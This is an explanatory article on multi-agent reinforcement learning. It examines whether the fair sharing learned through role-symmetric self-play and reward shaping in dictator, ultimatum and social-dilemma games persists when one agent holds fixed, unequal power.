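# Role-symmetric self-play and inequity aversion in multi-agent reinforcement learning: does learned fairness survive unequal power?

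## The games, the agents and the question

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error while their actions affect one another. Researchers use small games about sharing and cooperation, many borrowed from economics, to study when these programs share and when they exploit each other. Two training methods can produce fair sharing. In role-symmetric self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and takes every position in the game, weak or strong, equally often. With inequity aversion, the designer lowers a program's reward whenever outcomes are unequal. Outside training, though, a program often stays in one position. For example, a program that bargains for a large buyer holds the stronger position against every supplier.

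### How an agent learns

An agent is anything that chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the basic loop in which an agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a numerical reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from an observation, and is now usually a neural network. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the reward it collects over time.

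Later rewards usually count for less. The quantity to maximise is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. This matters for fairness because many of the selfish reasons for treating a partner well lie in the future, and a low γ removes them.

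Q-learning, one of the simplest learning rules, shows what happens in a single step. The agent keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, who apply the rule to a bargaining game, update the table after every round as follows:

new value = (1 − η) × old value + η × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate η sets how fast new experience overwrites old. If an action has the value 4 and now earns a reward of 6, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0, its new value is 4.2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally tries one at random. The rule has no term for the other player or what that player received, so if a fair habit appears, it has to come from the rewards.

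Extrinsic reward comes from the game itself, like points or money. The designer adds intrinsic reward, such as the inequity penalty, to shape what the agent learns.

When several agents learn at once, the simplest arrangement is for each to treat the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing as the others update their policies. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how another learns. Murphy notes that such learning may never converge. In the small games that theorists have analysed, if it does converge, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

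Self-play trains one learner instead of many. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. This is easy to arrange in chess, because a program can use the same policy for White and Black if the two sets of pieces are swapped in its input. Self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Murphy warns that this guarantee does not extend to other games, and that when both sides can gain or lose together, self-play may cycle through policies without settling or end in a policy that others can easily exploit.

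Chess is also convenient because the two sides have nearly the same job. In a game where one player proposes and the other responds, the two positions, called roles, differ in moves, information and payoffs. A single policy can still play both roles if its input specifies which one it currently holds. In role-symmetric self-play, the policy also plays each role equally often.

### Social dilemmas

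Much of the research on learned cooperation uses social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. The best-known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use (the row player's payoff comes first), it looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

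Defecting earns one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for that reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the general definition, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3 here), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting against a cooperator (4) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). A game of this form is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if there is also a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. When the two players have different payoffs, *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) requires the inequalities to hold for each player separately, so a game can be a dilemma for both players and still give one of them much higher payoffs.

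In a table like this, cooperation is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that real cooperation takes place over time and is a matter of degree. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a while. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the field for some time. A hit earns no reward itself, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the player who fired. The researchers found that trained agents developed aggressive policies when apples were scarce and rivals were removed for a long time. They then matched peaceful policies from settings with plentiful apples against aggressive ones from settings with few, and the long-run payoffs formed a two-by-two Prisoner's Dilemma.

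That procedure also defines a sequential social dilemma, which is a game played over many steps, together with one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. Researchers have to decide where to divide the two sets, for instance by choosing how much beam-firing counts as defection. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to larger groups and provided two games that later work often reuses. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if a player leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns that player nothing.

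### Ten units to divide

In social dilemmas, the players' choices affect both how much there is to share and who gets it. A simpler game fixes the total at 10 units, so that only the division varies. The player in the strong role gives x units, a whole number from 0 to 10, to the player in the weak role and keeps 10 − x.

If the game ends there, it is the dictator game. A player who cares only about its own payoff gives x = 0.

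The ultimatum game adds one move, a veto. After seeing x, the weak player may refuse it, in which case both players get nothing. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, derive the selfish prediction by working backwards from the last move. A weak player who cares only about units accepts any positive offer. A strong player who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount, here x = 1, so in theory the veto is worth about one unit. At x = 0 the weak player is indifferent, so an offer of nothing might also be accepted.

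The prediction assumes more than selfishness. Suppose the weak player's rule is to refuse anything below 5, and the strong player offers 5. Neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour, because a lower offer would be refused and refusing 5 would earn the weak player nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium between two selfish players, and Güth and Kocher point out that one exists for every possible split. To rule out the generous ones, the prediction also assumes that the threat to refuse is empty, since a selfish player who actually faced an offer of 4 would take it. A program that learns by trial and error does not reason this way. If low offers are refused early in training, their values in its table fall, and it may stop making them long before it could find out whether the refusals would have lasted.

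People do not follow the selfish prediction either. Güth and Kocher report that proposers in ultimatum experiments offer 40 to 50 per cent on average, which is 4 to 5 units of the 10. Responders almost always accept such offers and nearly always refuse offers well below 2 units. Because of those refusals, offering 4 or 5 units also earns the proposer the most, so a generous offer is weak evidence that the proposer is generous.

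The dictator game helps to separate the two motives. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, report that dictators in the classic version gave about 20 per cent on average. Around a fifth of them split equally and a third gave nothing. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games with real money, found clearly different outcomes, and concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. A human proposer gives roughly 2 units unprompted and another 2 or 3 because the other side can refuse. Even the first 2 depend on the setting. In another experiment that Engelmann and Strobel describe, dictators first earned the money in a quiz and then decided in strict anonymity, and more than nine in ten kept all of it.

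A trained agent that splits evenly in the ultimatum game might do so even if the responder could not refuse, or it might have learned to because responders refused low offers. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the agent without the responder's veto.

### What makes a role strong

The strong role is the one with more control over who gets what. That control can come from several sources, and experiments differ in which source they vary, so a result from one experiment may not hold in another.

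Larger payoffs are the mildest case of unequal power. Demir and colleagues built a version of Harvest in which half the agents earn 1.5 for every apple and the other half earn 0.5. All the agents can take the same actions, so the favoured ones are richer but have no more control over anyone else's apples. This hardly counts as power, though it does disrupt any method that compares rewards.

Having stronger actions is closer to the ordinary meaning of "power". In another version of Harvest by the same researchers, every apple is worth 1 to every agent, but half the agents have a wider beam for knocking others out of play. In the division game, the strong role's power comes entirely from its actions, since it sets x and the weak role cannot.

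Moving last is a less obvious source of power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives four language-model agents a shared pool of 120 units that partly regrows each round. Three workers each take up to 30 units without seeing what the others take. The boss has the same limit, but has the advantage of choosing last, after seeing what the workers took. In the ultimatum game, the weak role moves last, and that move is its only protection. Going first can be an advantage in other games, such as those Murphy describes in which a leader commits to a move and the follower can only choose the best response. The power that comes from the order of moves therefore depends entirely on what the last mover can still change.

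The fourth source is better information, which Borah's experiment also includes. A king who can take any amount first tells the others the size of the pool. The king may lie, and the others cannot check. Similarly, a strong player dividing 10 units can tell the weak player that there are only 6, offer 3, and keep 7. The weak player can still veto the offer, but has no apparent reason to because 3 looks like half.

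### What counts as fair

"Fair" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they can disagree about the same outcome. It can mean equal outcomes. It can mean the highest total, on the view that everyone's units count alike wherever they land. Or it can mean the best outcome for whoever ends up worst off, which economists call maximin. Suppose the strong role must choose one of these divisions:

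| Division | Strong role | Weak role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Equality selects A and the highest total selects C. Maximin selects B because the poorer player does best there, with 6. Murphy's textbook uses the name "fairness" for another formula, the product of the players' payoffs, which also selects B.

The plain 10-unit game cannot separate these ideas. Every accepted split adds up to 10, so concern for the total favours none of them, while equality and maximin both favour x = 5. Engelmann and Strobel point out that two-player dictator experiments in general have the same problem, because several motives usually lead to the same choice. Experiments that varied the cost of giving found that people differ. In one such study they review, 47 per cent of participants fitted a selfish pattern, 30 per cent a pattern that equality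 and maximin would both produce, and 22 per cent a concern for the total.

A claim that an agent is fair means little unless the measure of fairness is stated, and the choice of measure matters most when the roles are unequal. If each unit is worth 1.5 to the strong role and 0.5 to the weak one, as with the apples, handing over 5 units leaves payoffs of 7.5 and 2.5. Equal payoffs would require x = 7.5 if units could be split, giving 3.75 to each side, and maximin selects the same division. The total is highest, at 15, when x = 0, so a completely selfish dictator scores perfectly by that measure. Demir and colleagues reject plain equality as well, arguing that unequal agents can earn different amounts while cooperating equally.

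### From rotating roles to fixed ones

The case for training an agent in every role rests on an old intuition about justice, that people who may later be weak have reason to protect those who are weak now. In self-play, a policy that proposes in one round and responds in the next also receives the low offers it makes. Philosophers have made a related argument about people who must choose rules before knowing their own place in society.

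That reason depends on agents exchanging roles, and deployment can end the exchange. Under fixed asymmetric power, one agent always holds the strong role and may well be able to tell this from its observations. If its policy is frozen, the fair habit can survive simply because learning no longer changes it, though the agent may still act differently in situations it never met in training. If the agent keeps learning, each round in the strong role adjusts its policy towards whatever earns reward in that role. Does a policy that is fair when roles rotate stay fair when roles are fixed?

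## Training one policy in every role

Training one policy in both roles requires a loop that assigns the roles, records each role's reward, and uses both rewards to update the same network. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) published a complete version in *SPIRAL*. They trained language models on Tic-Tac-Toe, a miniature form of poker and a simple trading game to improve the models' reasoning. They scored every game as zero-sum, so their experiments provide no evidence about fair sharing, but the same loop can train a policy to divide 10 units.

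### The loop, step by step

In outline, and with the roles named as in the division game, the procedure is:

```
start with one policy; set baseline[strong] = baseline[weak] = 0
repeat:
    for each game in the batch:
        assign the two roles to two copies of the policy
        give each copy its observation (with or without its role)
        play to the end
        record each role's moves and each role's reward R[role]
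    for each recorded game and each role:
        baseline[role] = α × baseline[role] + (1 − α) × R[role]
        advantage[role] = R[role] − baseline[role]
        if advantage[role] > 0, make that role's moves more likely
        if advantage[role] < 0, make that role's moves less likely
    apply the changes from both roles to the one shared policy
```

Unlike Q-learning, this method, a policy gradient, adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. For every move a in role p, the network's weights change in proportion to

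A_p × ∇ log π(a | observation, p)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the move, ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the move more likely, and A_p is the advantage, the amount by which that role's reward beat its baseline.

The term "role symmetric" has another meaning in game theory. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) uses it for games whose players are divided into groups, such as buyers and sellers. Players within a group have the same actions and payoffs, and they don't have to switch groups.

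### Assigning the roles

If both players are copies of the current policy and the learner trains on both players' records, every game supplies one example of each role, however the designer assigns them. The assignment matters more when only one side is learning, as when the policy plays an older saved version of itself. A coin toss then balances the roles only on average. In about seven out of ten runs of 100 games, the learner will get the strong role between 45 and 55 times. Strict alternation gives exactly 50, but a policy that remembers earlier games can predict its next role.

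Whether roles change within an episode (one complete play) probably matters more for fairness. Suppose an episode has 20 rounds and the roles swap after each. If one copy makes a low offer in round 3, a partner that remembers it can make a low offer in return in round 4, and the first copy's rewards from both rounds enter the same discounted sum. If each copy keeps its role for the whole episode, all the rewards that follow a move in the strong role are also earned in that role.

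### Showing or hiding the role

Liu and colleagues name the role in the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the game. *Stratagem* (2026) describes doing the same with a role identifier placed in front of the prompt. Without such a label, two positions that look alike might require opposite moves.

In the division game, a player asked to choose x knows that it holds the strong role, but a designer can still hide who the players are or whether they will ever swap roles. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) hid the players' identities in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their Door game, one player has to stand on a switch to keep a door open while the other walks through to a goal. Each episode drew two players from a pool of five agents, and the observations did not show which two, so that agents could not specialise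 in one job and recognise partners who specialised in the other. The agents learned both jobs, and each could then use its own policy to infer which goal would explain its partner's moves. Across this and two other games, they identified the partner's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

This is a good argument for learning every role if the aim is to understand a partner, but a weaker one if the aim is fairness, because both players in the Door game receive the same reward and so their interests don't conflict. An agent that can tell what its partner wants may use that knowledge to help the partner, or to find the lowest offer the partner will accept.

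The designer can also reveal the role late, so that the policy has to commit to both an offer and the lowest offer it would accept before the coin toss. If the policy maximizes only its average reward, the delay does not change which commitments are best, because each commitment still affects its reward only in the role where it applies.

### Sharing a network or splitting it

Using one set of weights for both roles saves memory, and Liu and colleagues point out that any improvement in one role immediately gives the other a stronger opponent. Sharing works best when the roles need the same skill. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) studies one such game, in which an attacker divides pieces into two sets and a defender destroys one. Playing either role well depends on judging which set is more dangerous, so a single network trained to make that judgement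 can play both.

Lees and Matiisen (2026), in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, worked with a game whose roles overlap less. Tablut is an old Nordic board game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king, while 8 defenders try to escort him to a corner. AlphaZero, the self-play program that mastered chess and Go, uses the same output layers for both sides. Lees and Matiisen kept shared layers for features such as piece mobility, but gave each role its own output layers, or heads, to choose moves and predict the result. *Mastering Asymmetrical Multiplayer Game with Multi-Agent Asymmetric-Evolution Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains two separate agents side by side. It reports that one side starts winning too often, after which both stop improving.

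None of these works was about fairness, but how much of the network the roles share could affect it. With a fully shared network, what the policy learns about low offers as a responder may influence what it offers as a proposer. Separate heads limit this influence, and separate networks prevent it.

### The coin toss as a game of its own

Assigning roles by coin toss turns an unequal game into an equal one. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) describes this construction, called role-based symmetrization. Each player gets either role with probability ½, so a strategy must cover both. The paper motivates this with chess, where a good player should know how to play both White and Black. In the classical alternative, each player keeps one role permanently and never needs to understand the other, as is also the case under fixed asymmetric power.

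A cut-down ultimatum game shows how it works. The strong role gives either 5 or 2 of the 10 units. The weak role either accepts any offer or refuses an offer of 2. The strong role's payoff comes first:

| | Accept any | Refuse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Give 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Give 2** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two possible offers and two possible responses make four plans. A plan's payoff is the average of what it earns in the two roles. For example, a player who gives 2 and accepts any offer meets one who gives 5 and accepts any offer. The first earns 8 in the strong role and 5 in the weak one, an average of 6.5. Doing this for every pair gives the enlarged table, which shows the row player's average payoff:

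| | Give 5, accept any | Give 5, refuse 2 | Give 2, accept any | Give 2, refuse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give 5, accept any** | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Give 5, refuse 2** | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Give 2, accept any** | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Give 2, refuse 2** | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |

Both players now face the same table, so neither has an advantage before the toss. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to play "give 5, refuse 2", and also for both to play "give 2, accept any". Players average 5 in either equilibrium, so equal chances at the start do not by themselves favour equal splits.

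The table soon becomes unmanageable. The full ultimatum game has 11 possible offers and 2,048 ways to decide which to accept, which makes 22,528 plans and a table of more than 500 million cells. Tuyls and colleagues add that with n players the table also grows by a factor of n!, the number of ways to assign the roles, which is 24 for four players. Self-play avoids the table because a network that takes the role as an input is already a plan for both roles, and training improves it one game at a time.

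### Judging each role by its own average

A return of 5 is poor for a role that usually earns 8 but good for one that usually earns 2. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline, a running average of past returns, for each combination of game and role. They call this method role-conditioned advantage estimation.

Suppose the strong role has been earning 8 on average and the weak role 2. The table compares separate baselines with a single shared baseline of 5, giving the strong role's figure first:

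| Outcome | Returns | Advantage, separate baselines | Advantage, shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 2, accepted | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | +3, −3 |
| Gives 5, accepted | 5, 5 | −3, +3 | 0, 0 |
| Gives 2, refused | 0, 0 | −8, −2 | −5, −5 |

With the shared baseline, the usual outcome counts as a success for the strong role and a failure for the weak one, although neither did anything unusual. Separate baselines give it no credit either way. (In the published procedure, the baseline takes in the new return before the subtraction. With their α of 0.95, this shrinks every advantage by 5 per cent, so −3 becomes −2.85.)

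Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GameSmith* that any baseline that does not depend on the player's own actions leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and affects only the noise. In the table, for example, if the weak role accepts, giving 2 beats giving 5 by 3 units for the strong role under either baseline. Several later works, among them *Stratagem* and *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), therefore overstate the problem when they say that a shared baseline biases the learning signal. *From RLVR to RLSVR* applies separate baselines to a game between a poorly informed spy and better-informed civilians.

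The noise can still ruin a training run. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, their model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none somewhere between the 100th and 200th training step, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 12 per cent. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each role's mean return in the current batch, and applies this method to a cooperative card game as well as to competitive games. A running average also works poorly unless each game comes up often. Li and colleagues trained on hundreds of game variants, most of which came up only a few times, and found the SPIRAL baseline unstable. Scores peaked early, then stayed well below their starting level for most of the run. Their replacement combines the current batch's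 average with a prediction from the game's features, such as its rules and size. Training on division games with many pot sizes and payoff ratios is likely to run into the same difficulty.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, found that learning can stop even with separate baselines. If every game ends the same way, each baseline settles at the actual return and every advantage becomes zero. In the example, a policy that always gives 2 and always accepts would stay as it is. Their method compares a fast-moving average with a slow one. When the two are close and outcomes hardly vary, it raises the baseline for the common outcome and lowers it for rare ones, which pushes the policy to try something else. In a negotiation game against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model, a small model's win rate was 44 per cent with this method, compared with 15 per cent with SPIRAL's. The method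 could disrupt fair policies as well as unfair ones, since a policy that always splits evenly also produces outcomes that hardly vary.

None of these baselines changes what each role learns to pursue. As Li and colleagues describe it, the update treats each side in turn as the learner, holds the other side's actions fixed, and raises the learner's own expected return. In the example, an even split has an advantage of −3 for the strong role, so training makes that offer less likely. The weak role's advantage of +3 is credited only to its own move, accepting the offer. The update never combines the two advantages to evaluate the offer, even though one network made both moves.

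The scoring can also discourage equal sharing. In one game that Wang and colleagues use, two players bargain over a fixed sum of money, and the player who gets the larger share wins. An even split counts as a draw, so it earns a reward of zero.

### Forgetting a role, or never learning it well

A policy that practices every role equally may not play them all equally well. While training on Tablut, Lees and Matiisen's program got worse against its own earlier versions. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting between roles, in which new learning overwrites old. Their evidence is the decline itself, which could also come from the program forgetting how to play against older styles.

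They first doubled the store of past games from 8 rounds of self-play to 16 and rotated the board at random to vary the examples. They then played a quarter of the games against saved earlier versions of the policy, with the current version alternating between attack and defence. Each step produced a stronger final program.

The program still ended up winning more often as attacker than as defender. Up to the 75th of 100 rounds, it won about 70 to 80 per cent of its test games on either side. After that, its win rate rose to 86 per cent as attacker and fell to 52 per cent as defender. Lees and Matiisen could not tell whether their version of the rules favours the attacker or whether defending is harder to learn. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in a scenario with two infantry units against one,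 where the network seemed to learn the stronger side more easily.

In a bargaining game, this kind of drift would matter more than a lopsided score, because the policy in the strong role learns which offers succeed by playing against a copy of itself in the weak role. If that copy has never learned to use its veto well, low offers succeed and the policy learns to make them. It therefore makes sense to report skill in each role separately, against a fixed set of opponents, before reporting how fair the policy is.

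### Habits that only copies share

Self-play also produces conventions that policies from other training runs don't share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. A self-play policy settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy. A separately trained policy has probably settled on a different one, and if each policy's choice among the nine is random, their expected score together is only 0.11. The sensible choice with an unfamiliar partner is the tenth lever, the only one with a distinct reward.

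Other-play randomly renames interchangeable things during training, so that copies of a policy cannot agree on an arbitrary one. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points, these are the card colours. Policies trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but 2.52 with separately trained policies. Other-play raised the average with separately trained policies to 15.32. Twenty members of a board game club also played with an agent from each method, both trained with an extra task. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

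A fair split can also be a convention that only the policy's copies share. If they have learned to offer 5 and refuse 2, the even offers depend on a partner that refuses low ones, and a partner trained separately may accept anything. Other-play would not help much, because offers of 5 and 2 have different consequences and so are not interchangeable. The strong and weak roles are not interchangeable either. A more direct check is to pair the policy, in both roles, with partners from separate training runs and see whether its offers change.

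### Roles in Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is a public test suite of more than 50 multi-agent games that supports unequal roles. A player's role determines what it can observe and which actions it can take. The researcher supplies a list of roles, one for each player, and the software builds a game to match. In one game, 16 players harvest and replant berries. Eight earn a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight prefer green. Berries ripen fastest when one colour dominates, so both groups gain from planting the same colour but disagree about which one.

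During training, researchers know which roles exist, but not the mix of roles in the test or the unfamiliar agents that will fill the other places. This makes the suite a good check for private conventions. Its main score is the average return of the agents under test, which could be high because those agents exploit everyone else. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how the other players fare and how unequal their returns are.

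The suite supports training in every role but does not require it. In Agapiou and colleagues' baseline experiments, each agent "always played in the same role", so those results are for agents that specialized in one role. To use the suite for role-symmetric self-play, a researcher would have to have the same policy play every role.

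## What playing every role rewards

The training loop credits each move with the reward of the role that made it. The 10-unit dictator game is simple enough that we can work out by hand whether this leads a policy to share. Two copies of one policy play a single round, and a fair coin decides which copy holds the strong role. Nobody can punish a low gift later, so any reason to give must come from how the designer sets up the reward. The weak role makes no choice, so the policy is just one number, the gift x.

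### Learning from one's own reward

Suppose one copy gives x when it is strong and the other gives y. The first copy's expected reward is

½(10 − x) + ½y

Each extra unit the first copy gives lowers this by half a unit. The second term depends only on the other copy, so the first copy gets back nothing it gives. The best x is therefore 0, whatever y is. This remains true if the policy has to commit to x before the coin toss, when it does not know which role it will hold.

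The usual update holds the other copy's behaviour fixed, so it does not treat y as equal to x, even though the copies are identical. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) proves that the same holds for standard training when many agents share one network. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (2022) identifies this procedure with self-play and concludes that the resulting shared policy is a Nash equilibrium between the copies. In the dictator game, the only equilibrium is for both copies to give nothing.

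A policy that starts out fair moves towards that equilibrium. If both copies give 5, each averages 5. Giving 4 to a copy that still gives 5 earns an average of 5.5, so the update lowers the gift. The new policy then plays a copy that also gives 4, and its average falls back to 5. Giving 3 would now earn more than giving 4, and the gift keeps falling in this way until it reaches 0. Average reward is 5 at both the start and the end, so a researcher who watched only that number would not notice the change.

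Different payoffs do not help. If the designer pays each copy the square root of its units, the expected reward is ½√(10 − x) + ½√y, which is still highest at x = 0. If the game triples every gift before the weak player receives it, the expected reward is ½(10 − x) + ½(3y), and again the best x is 0. Tripling does make selfishness expensive for both copies, though. These are the average payoffs over the coin toss, with the row player's first:

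| | Other gives 10 | Other gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Give 10** | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
| **Give 0** | 20, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which giving everything away is the cooperative move. Taking turns in the strong role creates this dilemma but gives the policy no way to resolve it.

### Learning from both copies' rewards

A designer can instead credit the policy with what both copies receive. A change in x then changes the behaviour of both, so y = x, and the average reward per copy is

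½(10 − x) + ½x = 5

The gift cancels out across roles, so giving nothing, giving 5 and giving everything earn the learner the same reward. This kind of training therefore doesn't push a policy toward either fairness or selfishness.

To favour the even split, the reward has to be curved, so that an extra unit counts for more when a copy has little. With the square root of each copy's units, the average becomes

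½√(10 − x) + ½√x

This is 1.58 at x = 0 and 2.12 at x = 2, and it peaks at 2.24 at x = 5. Beyond 5 it falls, because the strong role is then the poorer one.

If gifts are tripled and there is no square root, the average payoff across the two roles is ½(10 − x) + ½(3x) = 5 + x. The best policy gives away all 10 units, leaving the strong role with 0 and the weak role with 30. This gift produces both the highest total and the largest gap between the roles. A policy trained this way looks extremely generous, but it would stop giving if the multiplier fell below one.

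The next table collects the best gift in each version of the game, assuming that units can be split:

| Payoffs | Credit for own reward only | Credit for both copies' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 | any gift |
| Square root of units | 0 | 5 |
| Units, gifts tripled | 0 | 10 |
| Square root of units, gifts tripled | 0 | 7.5 |

Every version has the same coin toss and equal turns in each role. The policy is rewarded for giving because it is credited with the other copy's reward, and the size of the best gift depends on the payoffs and the curve. The outcome in the last row is also unequal despite the curve. The strong role keeps 2.5 and the weak role gets 22.5, because each unit given away still triples.

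To reward an even split within each round, the designer also has to apply the curve to each round's payoff rather than to the episode total. Suppose an episode has 20 rounds, the copies swap roles after each round, and the designer takes the square root of each copy's total at the end. Each copy is strong ten times and weak ten times, so its total is 10(10 − x) + 10x = 100 for every x. The square root is always 10, so the learner is again indifferent between splits. Copies that take turns being exploited earn the same reward as copies that split every round evenly, but taking turns doesn't help an agent that later stays in the weak role.

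### When self-play amounts to reward sharing

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, use an update that credits both copies, and prove that in symmetric games it is equivalent to sharing rewards. The ordinary update uses the first copy's reward, R₁, to adjust the probability of the first copy's own moves. Theirs uses R₁ to adjust the moves of both copies:

R₁ × [∇ log π(first copy's moves) + ∇ log π(second copy's moves)]

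For example, if the second copy is strong and gives 7 units, the 7 units the first copy receives make the policy more likely to give 7. Without the second term, the policy would learn nothing from receiving them.

The proof first shows that two copies of one policy have the same expected reward. The expected value of R₁ is therefore half that of R₁ + R₂, so the update raises the two copies' joint reward. According to the appendix, the first step requires that the game look the same from both players' positions and that every starting situation be as likely for one player as for the other. The statement of the main result mentions only the symmetry of the game, but its proof relies on both conditions.

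The condition on starting situations is easy to break in a game with unequal roles. If the first copy always starts in the strong role, R₁ is 10 − x, and the same update drives the gift to zero. The coin toss restores the condition by making each copy equally likely to start in either role (the role-based symmetrization that Tuyls and colleagues describe). So the result applies to rotating roles if the designer includes the second term, but it does not support a general claim that self-play shares rewards.

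Aghajohari and colleagues also show that their update is zero on average in a symmetric zero-sum game, because whatever one copy gains the other loses. The same is true of the plain dictator game, because its payoffs always add up to 10, and subtracting 5 from each makes it zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. This is the indifference found above. Individual games can still move the policy up or down, but with no overall direction.

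*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves a stricter version for GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers in the same group. If one answer is used for both roles of a zero-sum game, and its rewards of r and −r enter the same group, they cancel exactly in every batch, so the model learns nothing from the game. The proof does not cover training that keeps the roles in separate groups. SPIRAL, the self-play method from the previous section, credits each role with its own reward, so it could still learn from zero-sum games.

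Aghajohari and colleagues tested their self-play update as part of a larger method that also trains the agent against an opponent that looks for the best reply to it. In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the full method produced agents that cooperated first and then copied their partner's last move. Agents trained without the self-play update opened by defecting. The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and defect by taking each other's coins. Agents trained with the full method scored 0.33 with copies of themselves, close to the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators would earn. Agents trained without the self-play update did not cooperate with their copies and exploited partners that always cooperated.

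These results are good evidence that crediting both copies changes what agents learn, but weaker evidence about fairness. In both games, mutual cooperation gives the highest total reward and equal shares, so the experiments cannot distinguish an agent that has learned to share equally from one that has learned to raise the total.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rotating roles resembles a thought experiment about justice. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people who have to agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar idea in the 1950s. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a person who chooses between two social systems and has the same probability, 1/n, of ending up in the place of each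 of the n members. Someone who maximises expected utility under these conditions picks the system with the higher average utility. For two players dividing 10 units, that means choosing x to maximise

½u(10 − x) + ½u(x)

where u is the utility of a number of units. This is the formula for a policy that learns from both copies' rewards.

Harsanyi's chooser selects a whole social system. Rawls's parties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Original Position*, agree on principles that everyone will then follow. In both cases, a person who chooses a rule of giving nothing also chooses to receive nothing in the weak role. Unlike these choosers, a self-play policy that learns only from its own reward makes a choice that binds nobody else, though it may be just as ignorant of its role. Ignorance gives a selfish chooser a reason to protect the weak only if the same choice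 determines how others will treat the chooser.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what such a person would choose. Rawls favoured maximin, the rule that selects the option with the best worst case. He thought this reasonable under three conditions: the person has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, the guaranteed minimum is good enough that gains above it matter little, and the alternatives include outcomes the person could not accept. The person behind the veil also chooses only once, and the choice binds them for life.

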